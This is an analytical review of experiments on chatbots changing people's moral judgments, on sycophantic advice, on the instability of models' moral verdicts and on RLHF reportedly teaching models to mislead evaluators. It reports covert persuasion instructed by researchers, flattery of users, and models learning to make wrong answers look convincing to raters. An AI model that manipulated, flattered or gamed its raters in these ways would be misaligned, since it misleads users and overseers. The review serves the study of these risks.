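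The deontological shift declined by 0.23 and the utilitarian shift by 0.16. Only the first decline was statistically significant, so Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological shift partly faded while the utilitarian one stayed stable. But declines this similar are weak evidence that one kind of change lasts longer. They also take the lasting shifts as a sign that people internalized the arguments. That is plausible, but the participants were judging the same 20 dilemmas for the third time. Someone who remembers deciding that the driver should swerve can repeat the verdict without remembering, or ever having accepted, the reason for it.

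### From dilemmas to policies

A second experiment tested whether the influence carried over to questions the chatbots had not discussed. Lyu and colleagues assigned 274 Americans to the deontologist, the utilitarian or no chatbot. After the dilemmas, participants rated eleven proposed policies on a seven-point scale.

People who talked with the deontologist chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination and 0.75 lower on utilitarian inclination than people who had no chatbot. Those who talked with the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.67 higher on utilitarian inclination than the no-chatbot group.

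The researchers estimated that the increase in deontological inclination reduced agreement with all eleven policies, which included mandatory vaccination, compulsory organ donation, a ban on private guns and the torture of terrorists. The reductions ranged from 0.52 points for free choice on abortion to 0.20 for the death penalty, which was the only reduction that could be due to chance. The increase in utilitarian inclination had no detectable effect on agreement with any of the policies.

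This uniform opposition is odd if people were applying a principle they had learned. Someone who now believed that nobody may use another person's body without consent would oppose compulsory organ donation, but might well support free choice on abortion for the same reason. Lyu and colleagues had predicted the uniform opposition, and attribute it to omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. Enacting a new policy is an act, so keeping the old one feels safer. If this explanation is right, people mostly carried over a reluctance to act from the dilemmas, and the same people should have been reluctant to repeal these policies if the policies had already been law.

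The policy estimates are less certain than the main results. They come from a mediation analysis, which multiplies the chatbot's effect on people's inclinations by the association between those inclinations and their policy views. Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of only the first. People who reject harm in dilemmas may oppose the policies for some other reason, such as a cautious temperament.

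### Pushing a rating up or down

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) moved the same people in both directions. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, who rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. In one act, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, the participant talked for five minutes with a chatbot running on Doubao, a ByteDance model, and then rated the act again.

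In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot was told to raise the rating if it was below 5 and lower it if it was above 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. The chatbot was also told never to reveal which way it was pushing. In the other four rounds, it chatted about harmless topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
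|---|---|---|---|
| Push toward stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Push toward leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot had a smaller and less consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers. Teng and colleagues suggest that this is because its instructions mentioned only immorality.

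The sample is small, especially for the push toward strictness, since many participants never gave a rating below 5. More seriously, the starting rating determined the direction of the push. Ratings are partly noise, so someone who rates an act 8 today is probably in a severe mood and would tend to rate it lower on another day without any persuasion. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. This regression to the mean moves ratings in the same direction as the chatbot's push. The neutral rounds don't rule it out, because their average rating started near the middle of the scale, where there is little room for regression.

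The study's overall persuasion score has the same weakness. In the persuasive rounds, it counts movement toward the chatbot's goal as positive, so a high rating that falls and a low rating that rises both raise it. In the neutral rounds, it counts every rise as positive and every fall as negative, so regression in the two directions would cancel out.

Teng and colleagues reply with a fairer comparison. They compared high ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower with high ratings from the neutral rounds, and did the same for low ratings that it had tried to raise. Immediately after the conversation, ratings had changed only where the chatbot had tried to change them. This is good evidence for a real short-term effect, although the comparison for low ratings includes only about two dozen people.

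The reply from Teng and colleagues is less convincing about the two-week effect. Between the second and third ratings, the high ratings from the neutral rounds fell significantly, while those the chatbot had already lowered did not. Teng and colleagues attribute the fall to regression to the mean and conclude that the persuasion lasted. But the difference between the two sets of ratings shrank, so some of the change that looks permanent in the table would have happened anyway. Lyu and colleagues provide better evidence of a lasting effect, because they assigned the direction of influence at random.

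Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally convincing. Teng and colleagues read too much into these ratings when they take them as a sign that participants did not notice the manipulation. It is hard to say what makes a conversation about cats and dogs convincing, and a rating of that conversation does not show whether a participant felt pushed in a different one.

### What being moved says about an argument

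These experiments suggest that if a developer rewarded a model whenever its moral arguments changed people's minds, the reward would be a poor measure of whether the arguments were sound.

In an incongruent dilemma, the two theories give contradictory verdicts on whether the driver may swerve. A sound argument has a true conclusion, so at most one of the two chatbots can have argued soundly for its verdict. Yet both shifted people's views, by 0.83 and 0.84 points on the standardized scales. At least one chatbot therefore shifted views that much with unsound arguments.

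Bayes' rule shows why this matters:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{moved})}{P(\text{unsound} \mid \text{moved})} = \frac{P(\text{moved} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{moved} \mid \text{unsound})} \times \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})}.$$

If sound arguments move 60 percent of listeners and unsound ones move 10 percent, then learning that an argument moved someone raises the probability that it is sound from 50 percent to 86. If unsound arguments move 55 percent, the probability rises only to 52. (These percentages are illustrative.)

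The two inclinations are not opposites, so a person can score high on both. In the first experiment, the deontologist chatbot raised the deontological inclination without significantly lowering the utilitarian one. The listeners therefore may not have adopted incompatible views, but the formulas imply that their verdicts on the incongruent dilemmas still moved apart. The chance of rejecting the harm in those dilemmas is $(1-U)D$, which rises if only $D$ rises and falls if only $U$ rises.

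A harder objection is that both chatbots may have argued unsoundly. The experiment would then show how persuasive unsound arguments can be, but not how persuasive sound ones are, and sound ones might be much more persuasive. Testing this requires questions with known answers. Costello and colleagues used such questions in their experiments on conspiracy theories, and with the standard GPT-4o they found no average advantage for the true side. Moral questions may differ from factual ones in this respect, but one result about language models suggests that they differ for the worse. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports an experiment that applied the same social pressure to language models on factual and moral questions, sometimes toward better answers and sometimes toward worse ones.

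The models in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* were selective about when to give way on factual questions, but not at all selective on moral ones. This is a reason to doubt that a model can judge moral arguments well.

### Could both sides have been giving good reasons?

Philosophers have long defended both theories, and a listener may have good reason to be persuaded by either. There is a reason to swerve, because it would save two lives, and a reason not to, because it would kill an old woman. The arguments from these reasons can both be sound, as long as neither claims to settle the matter. Someone who had overlooked one of the reasons should change their view on hearing it. Courts assume this when they let each side make its best case.

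Some of the results fit this more generous reading. In the congruent dilemmas, the chance of rejecting the harm is $U + (1-U)D$, which rises when either inclination rises. The scores therefore imply that both chatbots made people more likely to reject harms that both theories condemn. In the Hong Kong experiment, both pushes moved people away from the ends of the scale and may have made some of them more thoughtful.

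But under Teng and colleagues' instructions, the chatbot's choice of reasons depended little on the case. It was told to bring up considerations such as irreversible consequences to make a judgment stricter, and considerations such as the reversibility of the consequences to make it more lenient. A participant who thought the teacher's blow with the ruler was trivial could hear that the damage might be permanent, while one who thought it was terrible could hear that it might be undone. Each point may be worth considering, but the participant's own rating determined which one they heard.

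*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT advised people for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice shifted their judgments with or without an argument, so at least some of the influence of moral advice does not come from the reasons given for it.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) describes a study that gave older adults a model's counterarguments on two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, one can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, one has to push someone in front of the trolley to save the five. The researchers predicted more changes of mind about the switch, but 32 percent of participants reversed their judgment on the switch and 37 percent on the footbridge. The study had no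 group that heard human counterarguments, so it cannot show that the model was especially persuasive.

In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, each person heard only one side, so chance determined which theory they moved toward. A better test of the generous reading would have each person talk with both chatbots, in random order. If hearing both sides improves judgment, people's final views should not depend much on which chatbot they talked with last.

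The reply shows that the listeners need not have been foolish, but it does not make persuasion a good training signal. A model rewarded for persuading people can do equally well by arguing either side, so training on that reward does not favor learning which reasons outweigh the others.

### Arguments that raise money

Human-written moral arguments also vary in their effects, which researchers can measure by charitable donations instead of relying on what people say about their own views. In *Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate*, Schwitzgebel (2020) describes repeatedly failing, with two colleagues, to write a philosophical argument that made people give more, although moving stories about rescued children worked. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman therefore offered a $1,000 prize, half of it for charity, to whoever could write such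 an argument. Entries were supposed to be dry, without stories, named individuals or vivid emotional content.

The organizers received about a hundred arguments and tested twenty of them on some 2,500 people. Each reader had a 10 percent chance of winning $10 and decided in advance how much of it to give away if they won. In a second round, about 335 people read each of the five best arguments, while 471 people read a passage from a school physics textbook. The physics readers gave $2.58 on average, and the averages for the five arguments ranged from $3.32 to $3.98.

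The winners, Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer, wrote about trachoma, an eye infection that can lead to blindness. They say that $25 can prevent someone from going blind, and that most of us would pay $25,000 or more to save our own child's sight if we could. They argue that it is good to donate, since the suffering of a child in a poor country must matter more than a thousandth as much as our own child's.

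The moral premise is modest and hard to deny, but the factual one is less certain. When the organizers asked for evidence, Singer and Lindauer cited an estimate of $7.14 for a treatment that cures 77 percent of cases, and said they had raised the figure to be cautious. But trachoma usually blinds people only after repeated infections, so curing one infection is not the same as preventing one case of blindness. The conclusion could easily hold at a higher price. Still, the donations are no evidence of whether the price was right, because the readers had no way to check it.

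The other finalists used quite different premises. One appealed to the agreement of ethicists and religions. Another argued that failing to protect children from malaria is very similar to exposing them to it, which many deontologists would deny. The differences in donations among the five were within the range of chance, so the amounts raised give little guide to which argument was best. (Several different arguments for a true conclusion may all be sound, of course, and nobody held a contest for the best argument for keeping the money.)

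Readers also rated how persuasive the text was and whether it had made them give more, on a combined scale from −21 to +21. The trachoma argument averaged 8.4. The other four averaged between 3.2 and 6.3, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 4.7 for the physics passage, even though all four had raised donations substantially. People's reports of whether an argument moved them can therefore differ from what they do. A reward model trained on these ratings rather than on donations would have rated only one argument as good, instead of five.

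A follow-up, *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, tested 90 of the submitted arguments on 8,982 people. Arguments did better when they mentioned children, described the specific impact of a donation or stressed that a small sum could do a lot of good. Answering counterarguments was one of the weaker predictors of giving. Training a model on donations would therefore do little to reward answering objections, even though Wachsmuth and colleagues count this as part of what makes an argument reasonable.

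*Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) found that a story about a child helped by donations increased giving consistently, while philosophical arguments had weaker and less consistent effects.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared charity appeals written by AI and by people. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant read six social media posts for six cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts. The human authors in the first experiment were 16 people with academic training in behavioral science. In the second, they were 164 members of the public competing for $10 prizes.

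| | Machine-written posts | Human-written posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus per post, experiment 1 | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| Share of bonus per post, experiment 2 | 13.3% | 10.5% |
| Rated persuasiveness (1 to 7), experiment 1 | 5.09 | 4.84 |
| Rated persuasiveness (1 to 7), experiment 2 | 4.81 | 4.46 |

The AI's advantage was statistically significant each time but amounted to less than a third of a cent per post. This is much less impressive than AI's lead over professional canvassers, who had whole conversations to make their case. Caffier and colleagues did not test professional copywriters, and they showed all six posts on one page, which invited readers to compare them as a rater would.

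The experiment still provides evidence about appeal, because the researchers rotated the charities among the conditions so that human and machine posts promoted the same causes. The 280-character limit also left little room for reasons. GPT-4.5's posts used longer words, a more positive tone and more moral language. Caffier and colleagues caution that their comparison of wording cannot establish why people gave more. But if the human and machine posts offered much the same reasons for giving, readers who found the machine's posts more convincing were probably responding largely to how they were written.

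## Moral advice that people rate highly, and tests of the reasoning behind it

In several studies, raters preferred a language model's moral advice to a person's, including a professional ethicist's in one case. Other researchers have tested models by telling them the same dilemma in different ways, and found that their verdicts often change.

### Preferring the machine's answer

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an act was or was not wrong, and the acts ranged from shooting a dog to wearing a T-shirt at a funeral. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote one passage in each pair. The other was among the best answers from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course. Participants did not know that a machine had written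 any of the passages, and only seven guessed it.

Participants compared the passages on ten qualities. They agreed more with GPT-4's passages and rated their author as more virtuous, intelligent, fair, trustworthy and rational, and as a better person. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The effect size was large (r = 0.64), but it mainly reflects how consistently participants leaned toward GPT-4. Most had only a slight preference, with a median score of 1.4 on a scale where 0 means no overall preference and 10 means choosing GPT-4 every time.

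One pair concerned a man who holds a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs. Both passages condemn him and mention the effect on the victim and the man's addiction. The student calls the victim "hard-working", while GPT-4 cites his "right to safety and personal autonomy". The two passages are about equally sound. GPT-4's passages were also longer, averaging 405 characters against 324. Once participants learned that a chatbot had written half the passages, most could identify which ones, and 70 percent named word choice and length as differences. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style. Aharoni and colleagues accept that style may have contributed, but point out that style is hard to separate from content when readers use wording to judge quality.

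Undergraduates writing a few sentences are also easy to outperform. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, though The Decoder reports no significant difference in nuance.

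GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models now, so we can infer little from these results about how current ones would compare. The results do show why it is difficult to use such ratings for training. We cannot tell from the ratings whether GPT-4o already gave better advice than a professional ethicist or the raters were rewarding something else. Maier, a co-author of a study of bias in models' moral advice, told PsyPost that answers that seem compelling are not necessarily more sound. In that study, models favored inaction even more than people do. Unlike people, they were also biased toward answering either "yes" or "no".

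### Advice about one's own quarrels

The raters in these studies read about other people's problems, whereas someone asking about their own conflict has a stake in the answer. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied such cases in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did.

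They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, people described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot that either affirmed their side or did not. In the October 2025 version of the paper, people who talked with the affirming chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. In an experiment with imagined conflicts, they rated themselves 62 percent more in the right and were 28 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated the affirming answers as better, trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The effects remained after the researchers accounted for the answers' style, so a warm tone does not explain them.

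Participants reported these intentions soon after the conversation, and some may have been in the right. But when a user is in the wrong, taking their side pleases them and makes the advice worse, so optimizing for appeal can be harmful. The danger is greatest when a developer trains on ratings from the users who asked for the advice, because those are the people a flattering answer pleases.

### Telling the same dilemma differently

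Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on tests of models' moral ability and found that the tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments about carefully chosen scenarios. A model can match those judgments without having good reasons, and when it doesn't match them, the people may be wrong.

Consistency tests can detect wrong verdicts without an answer key. Suppose a model's verdict is that you should keep a promise, but when the same facts are given in a different order, its verdict is that you should break it. If the case has one right answer, at least one of these verdicts is wrong. So if the verdict reverses in a fraction $f$ of such cases, at least $f/2$ of all the verdicts are wrong. But consistent verdicts can also be wrong. A model that always advised people to do nothing would never reverse its verdict, and neither would one that consistently applied the premise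 that what is natural is good.

Tennant, Henke and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran the most recent large test of this kind in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). They used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face. A scripted user described each dilemma, gave one reason for acting and one against, then asked what to do. They varied the order of the reasons, whether the reasons came in one message or two, whether the user stated a view, and whether the user later added something relevant, something irrelevant or nothing. Across four models, this produced 48,000 conversations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the four models tested, scored each answer from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). On a sample of answers, its scores exactly matched those of human raters 86 percent of the time.

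The models passed part of the test. Remarks about the weather did not affect their verdicts, and relevant new facts changed them by as much as 0.66 points. But reversing the order of the two reasons changed whether the model recommended the act in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. By the reasoning above, a model whose recommendation changes in 22 percent of cases is wrong in at least 11 percent of its verdicts. Splitting the reasons across two messages changed the recommendation in 10 to 24 percent of cases.

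Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once, so some of these reversals may be random. But random reversals should favor the first and last reasons equally, and the models tended to favor the last. They did this when the reasons came in separate messages, but order made no significant difference when the reasons came together. Favoring the last reason may be reasonable, because someone who adds a reason after hearing an answer often means it as an objection, and a human adviser might give it extra weight too.

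It also matters that the researchers chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. If both options are permissible, a model can recommend each on different occasions without being wrong about what is permissible, but it misleads the user if it presents either as the only right choice.

When the user stated a view, the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro moved toward it by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2 to 6.5 percent of the scale. These average shifts were small, but single verdicts moved by up to 1.5 points. A model acting as judge also found that the reasoning contained more language rationalizing the user's preference when the user had stated one. A reader could not detect this from a single answer, because the model might have argued just as fluently for the opposite view if the user had held it.

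Claude Opus 4.6 did not shift significantly toward the user's view, but it was the least responsive to relevant new facts. In the dilemmas about AI agents, new reasons in favor of acting moved it by only 0.15 points. This may have been proper caution about such actions or mere stubbornness, and a consistency test cannot distinguish the two.

### Story, viewpoint and instructions

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were "the asshole". A separate language model rewrote each post in eleven ways. Some rewrites made surface edits, removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail. Others changed the viewpoint, retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. Others added persuasive remarks, such as "Everyone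 I talked to says I did the right thing".

Four models made 129,156 judgments of these versions. In each judgment, the model could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed.

| Model | Same text, repeated | Surface edits | Change of viewpoint | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 39 |
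| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 21 |

Surface edits changed verdicts about as often as asking again did, while changing the viewpoint had a much larger effect. In 37.9 percent of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after surface edits but changed when the viewpoint changed. Two human reviewers read a sample of 100 rewritten posts and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict.

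The effect of viewpoint is less certain because the researchers also changed the question. They asked the models whether the narrator was "the asshole" when using the original posts, but who was at fault or in the wrong when using the retold versions. A person can be within their rights and still behave badly, so some of the changed verdicts may be correct answers to the new question.

The last column shows what happened when the researchers left 100 original posts unchanged but moved the instructions into the system message, where developers normally put standing directions. On average, 22.5 percent of verdicts changed, nearly as many as when the viewpoint changed. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect the outcome. Effects like these are stronger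 evidence against good reasoning than the effect of viewpoint, since the placement of the instructions has no bearing on who behaved badly.

Giving the models only the story, with no instructions, had the largest effect. The share of answers that put the blame on the narrator alone fell from 38.2 percent to 9.2 percent. Another model sorted these free-form answers into verdicts, and it often disagreed with human annotators about the exact category. It was more reliable on whether the answer blamed the narrator at all, so the drop is probably real. The drop also fits what Cheng and colleagues found, because most people ask for advice by telling their story without instructions.

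The models did not simply believe whatever narrators said about themselves, however. One man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, adding self-justification slightly increased blame for the narrator. (The ELEPHANT benchmark tests a different kind of bias, by presenting the same conflict from each party's side.)

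Four models built to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the instructions changed. Three of them showed their reasoning, and the researchers searched it for signs that the model had rechecked its conclusion. Verdicts agreed across the different instructions in 76 percent of dilemmas where no rechecking appeared, but in only 38 percent of those where it appeared every time. Hard dilemmas probably cause both the rechecking and the disagreement. Even so, a rater who took visible rechecking as a sign of a dependable verdict would often be wrong.

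### Changing one's mind for good reasons

A good reasoner should sometimes change its mind, so a test shouldn't count every change as a failure. The experiment in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* was designed to separate helpful changes from harmful ones. Nine models answered questions with two options, some of which began with a note saying that experts, or most respondents, favored one option, without giving a reason.

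| Questions | Wrong answers corrected after a helpful note | Right answers abandoned after a misleading note |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |

The ratio of helpful to harmful changes, averaged over the models, was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. The researchers call the moral result directional blindness.

But before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark's only 50.3 percent of the time, about as often as coin tosses would. If a model's answers are unrelated to the answer key, the ones marked right and the ones marked wrong are effectively random halves of the same set, so a note contradicting the model should change both equally often. Chance-level accuracy would produce the moral result anyway, so the result is weak evidence that the models separately fail to tell good pressure from bad.

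The researchers repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models had agreed, to exclude ambiguous cases. Their counts imply that the models matched the answer key on only about 51 percent of these questions. When models agree with one another but not with the key, the cause may be errors in the key, the way the researchers converted the questions to two options, or a bias the models share, such as favoring the first option.

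In the same experiment, asking the models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering made them *more* likely to give in. On moral questions, the rate at which they abandoned answers after a misleading note rose from 37 to 51 percent, and for GPT-4o from 13 to 34 percent. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, one of the nine models tested, classify 250 moral cases in which this happened. It judged that the note had affected the reasoning itself in 82 percent of them, for instance by leading the model to treat what is commonly accepted as morally acceptable. The written argument then supports the changed answer, and a rater who sees only that argument may not realize that the model was under pressure before it wrote it.

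### High-minded reasons

GPT-4's appeal to "personal autonomy" in the robbery case is typical of how models write about morality. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six dilemmas to 13 models and sorted the more than 600 answers by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. People reason from punishment and self-interest at stages 1 and 2; from others' expectations and rules at stages 3 and 4; and from abstract principles, such as rights, at stages 5 and 6.

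About half of human reasoning falls at stage 4, and only about a fifth at stages 5 and 6. For the models, the figures were 10 and 86 percent. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models the register of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning. (A register is a recurring set of features of wording and sentence structure.)

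The high scores do not establish this. An argument is not faulty because it differs from what most people would say, and an appeal to rights may be sound. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of circularity, because developers train models to produce the kind of language that Kohlberg's highest stages describe. Language models assigned the stages, and no human annotators checked them. Models that wrote denser, more complex prose tended to score higher, so the judges may also have been responding to style.

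Kasat and colleagues most emphasize what they call moral decoupling, in which a model gives a high-stage justification for a lower-stage choice. But a choice probably has no stage of its own, because Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give for their choices. In his best-known dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife, and people at the same stage can disagree about what he should do.

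They also treat it as a flaw that each model reasoned at much the same stage in all six dilemmas. This is different from giving the same verdict on two versions of one dilemma, and it may be harmless, since one sound principle can apply to many cases. The study is better evidence about using stages to score models. A developer who rewarded high stages would give nearly every model high marks from the start and learn little about which of them reasoned well.

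### Would expert raters do better?

A developer could hire experts if ordinary raters reward the wrong things. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) asked people recruited online, business students and experts to compare Appiah's answers to 20 published questions from his column with answers GPT-4 wrote in his style. The experts were 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, according to Knowledge at Wharton. None of the three groups found one source's advice significantly more useful. When they had to choose, the people recruited online picked GPT-4's advice 60 percent of the time, while the business students and experts showed no significant preference.

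The experts may have been harder to impress, but 18 people are too few to show it. They showed no preference between the two sources, which could mean that the advice was equally good or that they failed to notice a difference.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested experts' judgment by giving moral scenarios in different orders to more than 300 professional philosophers, to other academics and to people outside universities. Some of the scenarios resembled the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. People who see the footbridge case first tend to judge the switch case more harshly, and the philosophers were about as susceptible to such effects as everyone else. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

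In a 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. This did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue, or said they already had a stable opinion about it, did no better. The order of presentation can therefore influence philosophers' moral verdicts as well as models'. Such instability means that something other than good reasons affected a judgment, but the judge may still be able to reason.

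Defenders of philosophical expertise reply that it is less about having reliable intuitions about cases than about evaluating arguments. Max Deutsch, for example, argues in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015) that philosophers' verdicts on thought experiments rest on arguments. This is a good reply here, because raters of moral arguments must notice when a word like "natural" changes meaning between premises, or when a conclusion doesn't follow. Philosophers constantly practice spotting such errors, and the experiments on order did not test this skill.

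The reply is less reassuring about soundness, which requires true premises as well as validity. The premises of moral arguments are often general principles, and the order of presentation affected the philosophers' judgments about those too. Philosophers may well be better than other raters at detecting invalid arguments but not much more reliable about which moral premises to accept. A developer who hired them could check this by showing different philosophers the same arguments in different orders and comparing their ratings.

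## The disputed finding that human feedback teaches models to mislead

People sometimes prefer the less sound of two arguments, but it does not follow that training on their preferences makes a model more misleading. To find out, researchers have to train a model on ratings and then test whether people judge its answers less accurately than before. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that they do. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

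Wen and colleagues use the term "unintended sophistry" for when a model gets better at convincing people that it is right when it is wrong, without its developers intending it. Earlier researchers had made models misleading on purpose, for instance by instructing them to deceive. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training would also make models misleading. The later dispute is largely about whether the training they used was ordinary.

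### Two tasks with known answers

In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage and had to choose between two possible answers and argue for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had settled which answer was correct. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem. Each problem had an average of 34 tests.

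The researchers trained the reading model in two separate runs, each with its own reward model. One reward model was trained on people's evaluations of arguments about such questions. The other was more general and was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to prompts the visitors write. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the people in a pilot study, who usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests.

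Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer in the reading task and could see the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. They earned more for correct judgments, and they did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Mistaken judgments, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
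|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed; *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the change under the general reward model as −1.8 points. The abstract reports that evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose by 24.1% and 18.3%, which are the percentage-point differences in the first and last rows. Those are relative increases of about 60 percent. In the first row, evaluators ended up accepting more than half of the wrong outputs, which is worse than chance.

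Wen and colleagues also examined how training changed the model's outputs. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. Afterwards, it defended one answer throughout. Such consistency is normally a merit in an argument, but here it removed a clue that the answer was wrong. The evidence the model invented also looked more relevant. One incorrect program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote for it but only 26.8 percent of the official ones.

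The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained model's outputs as on the original model's, so they had not become careless. The researchers also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of their wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

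### Why the experiment needed known answers

Approval ratings alone could not have revealed any of this. The share of answers that raters approve is

$$\text{approval} = c \times r + (1-c) \times w,$$

where $c$ is the share of answers that are correct, $r$ is how often raters accept a correct answer and $w$ is how often they accept a wrong one. Suppose half the answers are correct and raters accept 70 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Approval is then 55 percent. If training raises it to 64 percent, the model may have improved so much that 80 percent of its answers are correct. Or it may be no more accurate than before, while raters now accept 58 percent of its wrong answers instead of 40. Only someone who knows which answers are correct can tell these cases apart.

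Moral arguments have no answer key, so a developer who sees raters' approval of them rise from 55 to 64 percent cannot calculate $c$ or $w$. Researchers could partly work around this by testing only cases on which nearly everyone agrees, or by planting a logical error in an argument and seeing who notices. The first method leaves out the disputes in which people most want help, and the second tests an argument's validity but not its moral premises.

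### What went wrong in the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally intended to build on the experiment. They reran the published code for the reading task with the general reward model and again saw the reward rise while accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that the trained model chose the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98 percent of its answers, so they inspected the code and found two problems.

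The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could judge only whether the argument sounded right. The language model received the beginning of the story, but the code cut the text to fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), and the average passage has about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions. It judged that 88.6 percent of the training stories and 86.4 percent of the validation stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The language model therefore usually had to guess, and the reward model could not penalize a wrong guess supported by a convincing argument.

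A table in an appendix to the original paper omits the story from the inputs of both the reward model and the language model. But the code gave the language model part of the story, so readers could hardly have discovered either problem from the table.

For the corrected experiment, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both models. This required a language model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose along with the reward during training, from 49 to 72 percent. The original training had left accuracy at about 50 percent.

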